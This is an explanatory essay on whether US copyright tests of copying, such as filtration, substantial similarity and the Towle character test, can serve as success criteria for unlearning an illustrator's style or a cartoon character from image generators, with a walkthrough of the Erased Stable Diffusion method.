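# Legal tests of copying as success criteria for style and content unlearning

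## Copyright infringement and machine unlearning in outline

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model so that it stops reflecting something in its training data. Researchers first worked on it for privacy reasons, because European law gives people a right to demand erasure of their data, and a company may already have trained a model on that data when the request arrives. Now that models generate pictures and prose, developers also use unlearning when an author or a studio complains about copyright infringement. Copyright is the exclusive right to reproduce and adapt an original work for a limited period.

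In practice it is hard to know when unlearning is complete. Suppose the developer of an image generator receives two letters. One is from a living illustrator of children's books, who draws tiny figures in scratchy ink under big washes of pale watercolour. Users type her name into prompts and get pictures that look like hers, and she wants that to end. The other is from a film studio that owns a cartoon character still in copyright, a stout badger in a yellow raincoat, which the generator draws when users ask for it. The developer applies an unlearning method to each target, tries some prompts, and finds fewer scratchy figures and fewer badgers. To decide whether that is enough, it needs a success criterion, a rule fixed in advance for which measurements count as successful unlearning. One candidate is the test a court would use to decide whether one work copies too much of another.

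### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, the elements of copyright infringement come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). A plaintiff must show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and therefore much of the AI industry, divides the copying element in two. In *Rentmeester v. Nike, Inc.* (2018), Judge Watford explained that the plaintiff must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the defendant took enough protected expression to make the two works "substantially similar". Protected expression is the original, concrete form an author gives to ideas. Actual copying is a more ordinary question about what happened, but courts disagree about how to measure substantial similarity.

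Defendants seldom admit copying, so plaintiffs usually prove it indirectly, by showing access and similarity. Access means a reasonable opportunity to view the work. The similarity at this stage can be slight and can lie in unprotected parts of the work, as long as one would not expect it from two people working separately. Courts have also used the term "substantial similarity" for this, which Watford regretted. In *Woodland v. Hill*, Judge Lee (2025) addressed a claim that failed for lack of access. Rodney Woodland, a freelance model, accused the musician Lil Nas X of copying twelve of his Instagram photographs, each of which had drawn between eight and seventy-five likes. The court found that both men's use of Instagram established only a "bare possibility" that the musician had come across the pictures. If two works are strikingly similar, a plaintiff need not prove access separately,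 according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.17 Copying*. Either route creates a presumption of copying, which the defendant may rebut.

With a generator, access depends largely on whether the training set contains the work, which can be checked. The film studios suing the image-generation company Midjourney will be able to check. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

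The presumption can be rebutted because independent creation is not infringement. Resemblance alone, however close, is only evidence of copying. The U.S. Supreme Court imagined two poets, each ignorant of the other, who compose identical poems. Both poems are original, each poet has a copyright, and neither has infringed the other's. In patent law, by contrast, an inventor can infringe a patent without ever having heard of it.

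Copying alone is not enough for infringement either. Under section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protection never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. The Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction* explains this to jurors as the difference between the "how" of a work and the "what". Watford's case shows how much a defendant may take. In 1984 Jacobus Rentmeester photographed the young Michael Jordan on a grassy hill, leaping towards a basketball hoop in a pose based on ballet. Nike paid $150 to borrow transparencies of the picture and then hired its own photographer, who shot Jordan in a similar leap against the Chicago skyline. The court found the pose highly original and presumed that Nike had copied, but Nike still won because Rentmeester owned only his expression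 of the pose in that photograph, and the two photographs as wholes were too different.

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "concept" from copyright protection. Machine-learning researchers use the same word for whatever they want a model to stop producing, such as nudity, garbage trucks or a living illustrator's style.

### Removal and suppression

An image generator consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a procedure for turning a text prompt and some random noise into a picture. In the common design, the diffusion model, training software adds noise to millions of captioned pictures, has the model predict the added noise, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can start from noise alone and remove the noise step by step to produce a picture for a new caption. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*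 (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training, which reduces error on a finite set of examples, from learning, which reduces error on the whole range of cases from which those examples came. Developers train models so that they learn in this sense, but models also memorise some examples more or less individually, especially unusual ones.

A developer can delete a row from a database, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to find and delete one training picture in a model's parameters. Developers can pursue two goals, removal and suppression.

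Removal means ending the influence of particular training data on the model. The strict way is to take the pictures out of the training set and train a new model from scratch, which many researchers call the "gold standard". For large models the cost is often prohibitive, so most work on removal looks for a shortcut to roughly the same place. The usual definition runs as follows. Let $D$ be the training set and $S$ the forget set, the examples whose influence has to go. What is left, $D \setminus S$, is the retain set. Training involves chance (random starting values, random order of examples), so retraining on the retain set could yield any of a spread of models. Write $P(R)$ for the probability that retraining produces a model in some set $R$, and $Q(R)$ for the probability that the shortcut does. The shortcut counts as $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every training set, forget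 set and $R$,

$$P(R) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(R) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad Q(R) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R) + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, someone inspecting the final parameters can hardly tell which procedure produced them. The definition does not require the model to stop drawing the badger. If the retain set contains enough other badgers, raincoats and cartoons, the retrained model may still draw something very like him, and a method that faithfully approximates retraining should then do so too.

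Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, regardless of what information remains in the model's parameters. A developer can train the model further to steer it away from the badger, or leave the model unchanged and filter out any output that contains him. The filter has to recognise the badger, so the system still contains a good description of him. Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between unlearning methods and what people hope they will achieve. The first two are that suppression does not replace removal and that removal does not guarantee suppression.

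Removal and suppression each have a rough counterpart in infringement law. Removal corresponds to actual copying, which concerns whether the plaintiff's work went into the defendant's. Suppression corresponds to substantial similarity, which concerns the finished product, so a developer who compares outputs with drawings of the badger is measuring suppression. The illustrator who sent the letter could be asking the developer to take the pictures out of the model or to stop it making similar ones, and the developer could do either without the other.

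### The 2026 dispute over the word "unlearning"

The literature often conflates the two requests. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), for instance, introduces unlearning as the removal of "specific data points or concepts", but its formal definition covers only data points and requires the unlearned model to behave like one trained without them. Two position papers from 2026 object to this imprecision and propose opposite remedies.

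Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that, for language models, "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a precisely specified forget set, measured against a retrained model. Other methods should be called suppression, editing, refusal or filtering, as appropriate, because their goals depend on policy. For example, "Forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations, and the training data does not determine which.

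Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of a specified forget set, from "unlearning", which treats the forget set as a sample and removes the influence of every training example of the same concept. An unlearned model should match one that never trained on any of those examples. In their toy dataset of shapes, the forget set contains one star and two circles. After untraining, the model can no longer handle the star, because few other stars remain, but it still handles the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the remaining data. Unlearning has to remove circles and stars altogether. They classify removing an artistic style as unlearning, and removing copyrighted sentences from the Harry Potter books as untraining.

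Suppose the developer finds 400 scans of the illustrator's pictures. If the training set also holds unlabelled scans and work by her admirers, the model may still imitate her style almost as well after the 400 are deleted. Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for a complete forget set failed badly when given only part of it. They also concede that it may be impossible in practice to specify every example of a concept. They do not discuss a further problem with styles, which is that the full set would include pictures by other artists who drew in her style without copying any particular work of hers, as section 102(b) allows.

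An obvious objection to both papers is that users only see outputs, so a model that never draws the badger has unlearned him in every way that matters. Yoon and colleagues accept this where the aim is only to control outputs. They deny that it is evidence of removal, because rephrased prompts, a little further training, or even quantization (storing the parameters at lower precision) can bring back material that seemed to have been removed from a language model. If retraining a frontier model just for comparison is too expensive, they say, a developer should name the best available proxy or make a weaker claim. This seems right, and it matters more than who gets to use the word "unlearning". On their account, a criterion based on substantial similarity is a policy about outputs, so a developer who meets it should claim only to have suppressed the badger.

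### What must go and what must stay

A success criterion for unlearning must also cover what the model should retain, because a model that answers every prompt with grey static no longer produces the erased content. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) uses a simple criterion of this kind. Its object experiments use ten classes of everyday things and measure how often generated pictures fall into the right class. Accuracy on the erased class should drop, and mean accuracy on the other nine should stay high. *TILDE* (2026), which covers objects, artistic styles and characters, sets a more demanding criterion. The model should keep its quality, diversity and coverage of harmless subjects, and the stated ideal is the smallest departure from the original model that satisfies the forgetting constraint.

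Nine unrelated classes are an easy test, though, because one would expect any damage from unlearning to appear close to the target, in images of other badgers, other animals in raincoats, or other people's ink and watercolour. Bogen and colleagues raise this concern about Mickey Mouse, since stopping a model from drawing cartoons too close to him might mean making it unlearn cartoon mice that don't infringe. Copyright law can also help define what the model should retain, because it gives the developer no reason to remove anything that section 102(b) leaves free.

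The goal also changes what counts as damage. Suppose the model learned much of its skill with watercolour from the illustrator's pictures. If the developer promised suppression, a general decline in watercolours is a side effect that counts against the method. Under removal as Yoon and colleagues define it, the unlearned model should produce worse watercolours, because a model retrained without her pictures would, and keeping the skill would be a sign of failure. A developer therefore cannot interpret its retention scores until it has chosen between the two goals.

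Evaluators should set thresholds for both sides in writing before testing begins. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes this step in its protocol and treats a pass as evidence only for the paths, conditions and times that the evaluators covered.

### Why developers look to the law

In most unlearning experiments, the researchers who built the method also choose the classifier, the prompts and the passing score. An outside standard is appealing even if nobody suspects them of cheating. Judges developed infringement law in disputes over telephone listings and sports photographs, and developers cannot adjust it to make a method look better. The law also draws a line, though a blurred one, between taking too much and taking what anyone may take. Yoon and colleagues' Stephen King problem is that otherwise whoever writes the policy decides where to draw such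 lines.

This standard is also attractive because a developer may have to meet it in court. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, alleging that its models can generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. Midjourney argues that fair use, a defence for certain unlicensed uses, covers its training. According to Sizov (2026), in *Midjourney*, the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they do not want to close the company down, only to make it stop copying their films and shows. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney has since tried to narrow the case and that the studios are resisting. Remedies in such suits can include statutory damages and the destruction of infringing articles.

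Anyone applying an infringement test needs a reference work, which is a particular copyrighted work to compare with the output. The film studio can supply hundreds of drawings of the badger. The illustrator also has hundreds of pictures, but she does not say in her letter that the generator copied any particular one.

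## Separating a style from the expression the law protects

A generated picture can look like an illustrator's work because it is in pale watercolour, because the figures are tiny, or because it repeats a scene from one of her books. Copyright covers only some of these similarities, so US courts set aside the elements anyone may use before they compare two works, a step known as filtration. In Rentmeester's suit over the Michael Jordan photograph, these elements included ideas, concepts and anything in the public domain, according to the National Law Review. Someone who writes a success criterion for unlearning has to do the same sorting before there is any output to look at.

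### Ideas, stock elements and arrangements

Originality is the easiest condition to meet. Under *Feist*, the Supreme Court case about telephone listings, the author must have created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) quotes the Court's remark that the required level is "extremely low". Every picture the illustrator has published almost certainly meets it. But her copyright covers only what originated with her, so if she traced the moon in one picture from a Victorian almanac, others remain free to copy that moon.

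Ideas are harder to separate from protected expression. The usual starting point is the Second Circuit's *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), in which Judge Learned Hand compared a hit play, *Abie's Irish Rose*, with a film, *The Cohens and The Kellys*. In both, the children of a Jewish and an Irish family marry in secret, the fathers quarrel, grandchildren arrive and the families reconcile. Hand reasoned that a description of any play becomes more general as it leaves out more of the incidents, until it gives only the theme, or perhaps just the title. Protection stops somewhere along this series, because otherwise the playwright would own her ideas. Hand did not think anyone could say where: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." He still found this case easy, because religion drove the play but did not appear in the film, and the playwright could no more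 monopolise what the two had in common than the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

One can write out the same series for a picture. Suppose that the illustrator's best-known picture, *The Night Ferry*, shows a girl and a dog in a rowing boat. From the most specific description to the most general, it might run:

1. every line and stain on the sheet;
2. a girl in a knitted hat and a three-legged dog, half an inch high, rowing across the bottom left corner under a lilac wash, with a patch of bare paper for the moon;
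3. tiny, scratchy figures in a boat under a huge pale sky;
4. small figures in a big landscape, in ink and watercolour;
5. a picture about feeling small.

Anyone may paint a picture that matches hers only at level 5. An artist who copies everything at level 2 is probably infringing, and one who stops at level 4 is probably safe. What most people would call her style is around levels 3 and 4, where Hand's boundary is hardest to place.

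Hand's method also suits stories better than pictures. Litman (2015) points out in *Silent Similarity* that the film in *Nichols* was silent, and that Hand examined neither the play's dialogue nor the film's images. He compared summaries, and a summary of *The Night Ferry* leaves out most of what the illustrator would say she had made. Judge Lewis Kaplan went further in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.* (2005), a dispute over two photographs of a man in a white T-shirt and a lot of jewellery. As Sobel recounts, Kaplan doubted that an artwork has an idea separate from its expression, since part of an artist's idea is "to depict a particular subject in a particular way".

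Copyright does not protect some elements even though they are quite specific. Lawyers call them *scènes à faire*, and the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1987), defined them as incidents, characters or settings that are "indispensable or standard in the treatment of a given topic". A moon over a night crossing is an example. Hand made a similar point when he wrote that the comic Jew and the comic Irishman were stock figures, and that the film had taken no more from the play than decades of earlier versions already contained.

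If filtration ended there, almost nothing in a picture would be protected, since every picture consists of colours, lines and subjects that nobody owns. Courts therefore also protect an original selection and arrangement of these elements. Sobel cites a Ninth Circuit decision that upheld a verdict based on five musical elements, none of which the songwriters could have protected alone. How closely a defendant must copy to infringe then depends on how much creative choice the author had. *Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) notes that some works get only a "thin" copyright, which covers only virtually identical copies. The Third Circuit gave a weak copyright of this sort to a realistic painting of a cardinal, reasoning that the bird's anatomy and plumage had dictated most of the artist's choices. Sobel objects that the flat, shadowless bird on a white background follows a convention and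 would look unsettling in a real garden. If he is right, judges can filter out a style without recognizing it as a style.

### What Columbia took and what Nike took

Saul Steinberg's cover for *The New Yorker* of March 29, 1976 shows the world as a self-absorbed Manhattanite might see it. Four detailed city blocks fill the lower half. Beyond the Hudson River, the rest of the United States is a strip of brown and a small green trapezoid, and China, Japan and Russia are flat shapes on the horizon. Columbia Pictures later advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a film about a Russian who defects in New York, with a poster that shows the opposite view, east across the Atlantic to Moscow. The studio's art director admitted that he had bought a poster of Steinberg's cover, hung it in his office and told the artist he hired to use it.

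Judge Stanton of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He accepted that Columbia was free to use the idea of a map drawn from a self-centred point of view. But both posters show the view straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues before it reaches a river. Both have a thin band of blue wash for the sky, a red band for the horizon and street names in childlike, spiky capitals. Columbia's artist had imitated the water towers, the cars, a red sign above a parking lot and even the mistakes in Steinberg's shadows. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so the resemblance could not have come from both men drawing the same real ones. Columbia argued that the shared elements were *scènes à faire*. Stanton agreed that one expects pedestrians, lamp posts and water towers in a drawing of New York, but Steinberg objected to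 how Columbia had drawn them.

Lawyers mostly cite the decision for Stanton's remark that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'", which he gave as the reason the "striking stylistic relationship" between the posters mattered. It is hard to tell how much the result depended on that relationship. Sobel thinks it was the court's focus, but Buccafusco thinks Stanton conflated the evidence that Columbia had copied with the question of whether it had copied too much. Buccafusco also points out that when Stanton called the sketchy manner one of Steinberg's "hallmarks", he was relying on a reputation built by other pictures. The posters shared a particular layout of a particular place as well as a style. Steinberg conceded that other people had published posters of other cities in the same manner as his, but Stanton treated this as irrelevant, so he never had to decide whether those posters infringed.

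In the Ninth Circuit's *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), Rentmeester owned his expression of Jordan's pose, including the camera angle, timing and shutter speed, but not the pose itself. The judges gave his photograph broad protection because he had made so many free choices. One was to use a basketball hoop as a prop, which Watford's opinion, as quoted by Courthouse News, called "whimsically out of place". Rentmeester still lost, because Nike's selection and arrangement had produced an "unmistakably different" picture. The Jumpman logo, which Nike derived from its own photograph, resembled his even less. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Reviews Copyright Infringement Suit Over 'Jumpman' Logo* quotes the court's description of the logo as "merely a solid black silhouette".

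Columbia lost after copying a style together with a composition, while Nike won after copying a subject and a pose but not the rendering. Neither court had to decide a complaint like the illustrator's, which is about her style on subjects she has never drawn. *Hayuk v. Starbucks Corp.* (2016) comes closer. Hayuk, an artist who paints overlapping rays of bright colour, sued over a Starbucks campaign that used similar rays. She claimed that Starbucks had taken the "core" of her work, but did not allege that any advertisement closely copied a particular painting. The court dismissed the case because she had described, in a phrase Buccafusco quotes, "a set of unprotectible concepts or methods". The ruling counts against the illustrator, but it came from a trial court, and Sobel notes that no appeals court has affirmed a refusal of this kind in an opinion that binds other courts.

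### Why a character is easier to specify

A character, like a style, can run through many works, but courts have been more willing to protect characters. Hand speculated in *Nichols* that if *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a later playwright might infringe by imitating Malvolio closely enough, but not merely by writing about another vain steward who falls for his mistress. He added that the less an author develops a character, the less copyright protects it.

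The Ninth Circuit turned this into a test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), where it had to decide whether Batman's car, the Batmobile, counts as a character. As Sobel sets out the test, a character qualifies for protection if it

- has physical as well as conceptual qualities;
- is "sufficiently delineated" for people to recognise it as the same character whenever it appears, which requires consistent traits but not a constant appearance; and
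- is "especially distinctive", with some unique elements of expression, so that it is more than a stock character.

The Batmobile passed, even though comic books, a television series and a film had each given it a different look.

The film studio's badger should pass too. He has a body in the drawings and a personality in the films, where he is, say, pompous, generous and afraid of ducks. The studio can list his recurring traits, such as a white stripe that bends over his left eye and a raincoat fastened one button out. Making the list also shows that the studio cannot claim stout badgers or yellow raincoats in general. A badger described only as wearing a yellow raincoat is probably still an idea, about as detailed as Hand's vain steward.

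This matters because courts sometimes protect too much. A federal court in California stopped Honda from showing a car commercial because it found the commercial substantially similar to the James Bond films. The similarities included a high-speed chase, a grotesque villain and a calm, British-looking man in a tuxedo. The court thought viewers would probably think of Bond. Sobel replies that they would also think of Bond if Honda had named the car after him, and that copyright does not stop anyone from evoking a character. By the same reasoning, if an output merely reminds people of the badger, that is weak evidence that it contains him.

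The illustrator could also list the recurring traits of her style, such as scratchy ink, pale washes and tiny figures. But these could apply to a whale, a railway station or a bowl of fruit, whereas the badger's traits all describe that one badger. An observer can usually say whether the badger is in a picture, but her style can be present to any degree, and two observers may disagree about which of its traits matter most.

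Courts are also less willing to pool an artist's works than a character's appearances. In *Dean v. Cameron* (2014), which Buccafusco quotes, a New York trial court held that a plaintiff cannot offer a whole body of work for comparison when the works share little beyond "style". The studio can therefore use all its films to define the badger, while the illustrator may have to choose one picture at a time.

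### Sobel's case against the slogan

Sobel thinks that "you can't copyright style", a common defense of image generators, is at best meaningless and more likely wrong. It is meaningless if "style" just means whatever courts decline to protect, because any feature a court protects would then count as expression by definition. The slogan is informative about the law only if style is defined independently, and people use the word for at least three things: a genre such as pointillism, the manner of one artist, and the look of a single picture.

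Sobel accepts that copyright does not protect genres, but he otherwise defines style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices. Under the rule about selection and arrangement, an original combination of unprotected elements can be protected expression. A style is a combination of such elements, so he concludes that some of what people call style is sometimes protected. On this reading, *Steinberg* is an ordinary application of the rule.

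The argument works for a combination that appears in one picture. Extending it to the manner an artist carries from one picture to the next requires a further step, because a plaintiff normally has to show similarity to a particular work. Sobel argues that judges apply this requirement more loosely than people suppose. They consider several works together when a case concerns a character, as in *Towle*, and sometimes when it concerns a series. In a case about a book of trivia questions on the television comedy *Seinfeld*, the Second Circuit added up what the publisher had taken from eighty-four episodes.

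Sobel also imagines a painter who has made 500 portraits. A user asks a generator for a portrait in her style, and no reasonable jury could find the output substantially similar to any one canvas, so her infringement claim would fail. But if she has printed all 500 in a coffee-table book, the book is also a work, and a jury might find the same output similar to the book as a whole. Sobel concludes that one should not put much weight on where a "work" begins and ends, since artists can repackage their pictures, and that the distinction between ideas and expression already sets the limits of protection. The example is of limited help because it stipulates that a jury could reasonably find the output similar to the book, and people disagree about whether a shared manner is enough for that finding.

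Sobel's real-life example is close to the case of the illustrator who wrote the letter. Hollie Mengert draws and designs for the animation industry. In 2022 a Reddit user further trained Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, on thirty-two of her illustrations and posted the result for anyone to download. The outputs have different compositions from hers, but Sobel finds the overall resemblance striking. He writes that most observers, himself included, could say little more than "they just do" when asked why the outputs resemble her work. He suspects this is typical, because generators are good at reproducing similarities that people can see but cannot describe, and lawyers have to describe them.

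Mengert herself said that the model "isn't actually mimicking my style". She recognised brush textures and some colours and shapes, but not the decisions she would have made about the characters. The imitation would therefore have counted as successful if the criterion relied on outside observers, but not if it relied on the artist.

### The case for keeping style free

Sobel says he is describing what courts do, and he grants that there are powerful arguments for a narrower copyright. There are also precedents for the view that style is unprotected. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court explained that an author who writes a book on perspective gets no exclusive right to draw in perspective, even if nobody has drawn that way before. In 1972 a trial court gave the example that anyone may paint three women in a Cubist manner, as long as they do not substantially copy Picasso's portrait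 of three women. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a suit by authors over the training of a language model, Judge Chhabria wrote that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is". Buccafusco counts about as many decisions on one side as on the other.

He thinks both groups of judges are right, because style is partly expression and partly idea, and he looks for another way to limit its protection. He argues that copyright attaches to works, not to artists. Six pictures by a single painter should therefore get the same protection as they would if six different painters had made them. If the single painter could also claim the style the pictures share, her rights would extend to pictures in that style that nobody has made yet.

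If copyright protected style, it would be hard to say who owned what. The company that sued Honda owned sixteen Bond films but not *Never Say Never Again*, which is very similar to them. A painter sold the copyright in one picture of a cardinal and then painted another very like it, and the buyer's side claimed that he had infringed his own earlier work. If the sale had included his style, he might have had to stop painting birds in his usual way. Well-known artists would also have broader rights than obscure ones, because judges recognise their style.

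Buccafusco proposes that a defendant should infringe only by copying both the formal features of a work and the subject to which the author applied them. Steinberg would still win, but he could not object to pictures of Beijing or Washington, D.C. in the same manner. The owners of Jean-Michel Basquiat's copyrights could not object to a generated portrait of Snoop Dogg in Basquiat's style, because as far as anyone knows Basquiat never painted him. He did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a generated portrait of Freddy would need closer examination. Under this rule, most of the generated pictures that upset the illustrator would be lawful.

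Sobel anticipates the point about subjects. He imagines a prompt for a princess in an airport that includes Mengert's name, and a defendant who argues that Mengert has never drawn an airport. He thinks this defendant picks out the elements that are easiest to name and ignores the innumerable ones that Mengert's name adds to the picture. The two scholars agree on most of the case law but differ mainly over whether a new subject should be enough to defeat a claim.

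Buccafusco's rule would be easier for a developer to apply, but a subject, like a plot, can be described at many levels of generality, so the rule still faces Hand's problem of choosing one. A whale under a night sky is a different subject from a girl and a dog in a boat, but both could be described as a solitary traveller at night. When a painting has no statable subject, Buccafusco compares formal features alone, so the rule gives the least help to artists like Hayuk, whose pictures consist almost entirely of what people call style.

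Policymakers could instead deal with imitation outside copyright. The US Copyright Office, in its 2024 report on digital replicas, acknowledged artists' worries about imitation but advised against including artistic style in a new federal law. Foong (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, considers Australian law in light of the American lawsuits and warns against stretching the distinction between ideas and expression to fit generators. Foong does not dismiss the harm, and gives the example of people using ChatGPT to redraw photographs in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. The article proposes regulation based on unfair competition law, which might include compensation schemes and technical guardrails against imitating distinctive styles. Under that approach, a developer could have an excellent reason to suppress the illustrator's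 style, but copyright law would not provide a standard for how much suppression was enough.

### Sorting the illustrator's pictures

The developer can go through the illustrator's work feature by feature, using *The Night Ferry* as the reference work. The table shows how US law would likely treat each feature.

| Feature | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Palette: pale lilac, grey and lemon washes | Free | Nobody owns a colour, and the *Hayuk* court treated a recurring use of colours and shapes as a concept |
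| Line: scratchy ink | Free as a technique, disputed as part of a picture's expression | *Baker* leaves ways of drawing open to all, but Stanton counted a sketchy manner as an ingredient of expression |
| Subject: children and animals travelling at night | Free | It is an idea, and the moon and the boat are stock elements |
| Composition, as a habit: tiny figures under a huge sky | Free | It is a general scheme that fits countless pictures |
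| Composition, as in *The Night Ferry*: the placing of boat, wash and moon | Protected | It is an original selection and arrangement |
| Recurring figures without names or traits | Free | They are too faintly drawn, like the lovers in *Nichols* |
| The girl in the knitted hat and her three-legged dog | Protected, if they recur with consistent traits | They should meet the *Towle* test |
| All the stylistic features together, on a new subject | Disputed | Sobel thinks the combination may be protected, and Buccafusco would require a similar subject as well |

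"Free" here applies to a feature taken alone. Pale lilac is free, but the lilac wash is also one of the choices that make up *The Night Ferry*. A copyist who reproduces it along with the boat, the figures and the bare-paper moon cannot defend the whole by pointing out that each part is free. A developer who deletes the free features from the comparison one by one would also delete their arrangement.

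Suppose a user types the illustrator's name and asks for a fox on a bicycle. The generator draws a tiny, scratchy fox low in the corner, under a large pale yellow sky. The law doesn't protect any of these similarities on its own, and the combination belongs in the last row of the table. Another user asks for a girl and a three-legged dog rowing at night, and gets the knitted hat, the lilac wash and the patch of bare paper in the same places as in the illustrator's picture. This output copies protected expression even on Buccafusco's narrower view.

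The illustrator's letter is mostly about pictures like the fox. More careful measurement cannot settle the dispute over them, so the developer has to specify in its criterion how to count them. A developer that counts the fox as a failure may hold the model to a stricter standard than copyright does, while one that counts it as a success relies on courts continuing to let anyone use an artist's style as long as the result doesn't match a particular picture.

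## How a concept in machine learning differs from protected expression

Sorting the illustrator's pictures into free and protected features gives the developer a legal description of what to suppress, but unlearning software instead takes a name, a set of examples or a classifier's label. The concept is whatever that input picks out. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, acknowledge that "concept" has no standard definition. They sort the usual targets into five rough groups, which are objects, celebrities, artists' styles, "not-safe-for-work" material such as nudity, and intellectual property, by which they mean characters such as Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear. Copyright clearly protects only the last group.

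### Names, examples and labels

The easiest way to specify a target is by name. *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) uses two lists of prompts. The first describes scenes in Vincent van Gogh's style, such as a happy dog, and the second describes the same kind of scene by other artists, some of them invented, such as Fvlgvzswlp Lowlqufgjtl. The lists differ only in the artist's name, so "Van Gogh's style" comes to mean whatever the model does differently when his name is in the prompt.

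Users ask for a style in many ways, so *Unlearn in Context* (2026) puts the artist's name into more varied prompts. One of its targets is Kelly McKernan, a painter who joined an early lawsuit against the makers of Stable Diffusion. A typical prompt asks for a fox with a bushy tail in McKernan's style. The experiment generates 1,000 pictures to check for the style, and uses 960 prompts to test whether the model can still imitate 24 other artists. The more varied prompts still depend on the artist's name.

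Defining the target by example pictures brings it closer to a reference work. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) try a simple method, gradient ascent, in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Copyright Infringement Unlearning from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on a captioned picture, and gradient ascent adjusts them to increase that error. The developer could run this on *The Night Ferry* itself. But the error covers the whole picture, so the adjustment would push the model away from lilac washes and moons as well as from the illustrator's arrangement of them.

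The third option is to let a classifier define the target: the badger is whatever the classifier labels "badger in a yellow raincoat". Researchers mostly use labels to score the result of unlearning. Suitable classifiers are scarce, though. As *TILDE* points out, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, knows only 1,000 categories and cannot recognise Van Gogh's style or Pikachu. Many researchers turn to CLIP, a pair of neural networks that convert a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$. Training brings the lists for a picture and its own caption close together, and the usual measure of closeness is

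$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tests whether a style has been removed by giving CLIP the generated picture and the name of the style. The target is again whatever a model associates with the name, but here that model is CLIP instead of the image generator.

### What Erased Stable Diffusion erases

An influential early method shows what it means to unlearn a name. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The generator is long out of date, but researchers still use ESD as a baseline. Let $x$ be a picture, $c$ the name of the concept, $\theta^*$ the original parameters and $\theta$ the new ones. The aim is a model in which

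$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The term $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ measures how strongly the original model associates the picture $x$ with the name $c$. Dividing by it makes pictures with a stronger association less likely, and $\eta$ controls how much less.

A diffusion model predicts noise and does not compute these probabilities, so the formula needs translating. By Bayes' theorem, $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to $x$ eliminates $P(c)$, which does not depend on the picture, and each remaining gradient corresponds to a noise prediction. Write $x_t$ for an unfinished picture at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ for the predicted noise. The training rule becomes

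$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big].$$

In practice, the software repeats four steps a thousand times:

1. The model in training starts a picture from the artist's name and stops partway.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name as its prompt and once with no prompt.
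3. The software subtracts the second prediction from the first. The difference, in square brackets above, is what the name contributes.
4. The software adjusts the new model so that, when it gets the name, it predicts the unprompted noise minus $\eta$ times that contribution.

This procedure uses none of the artist's work. Gandikota and colleagues present that as an advantage, since the method needs only a name and no new data. But the original model's associations therefore determine the target. If the model connects the illustrator's name with scratchy ink, bedtime stories and the photograph on her book jackets, ESD trains the model away from all of them. If the model learned *The Night Ferry* from scans that do not mention her, the bracketed term may contain very little of that picture.

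Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention parameters, through which the words of the prompt influence the picture. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x removes his style when a user names him and leaves other artists' styles largely intact. ESD-u changes the other parameters, which contribute to a picture whether or not the prompt mentions the concept, so it also removes traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity. The illustrator could object to using ESD-x for styles, because a user who describes her style without naming her may still get it.

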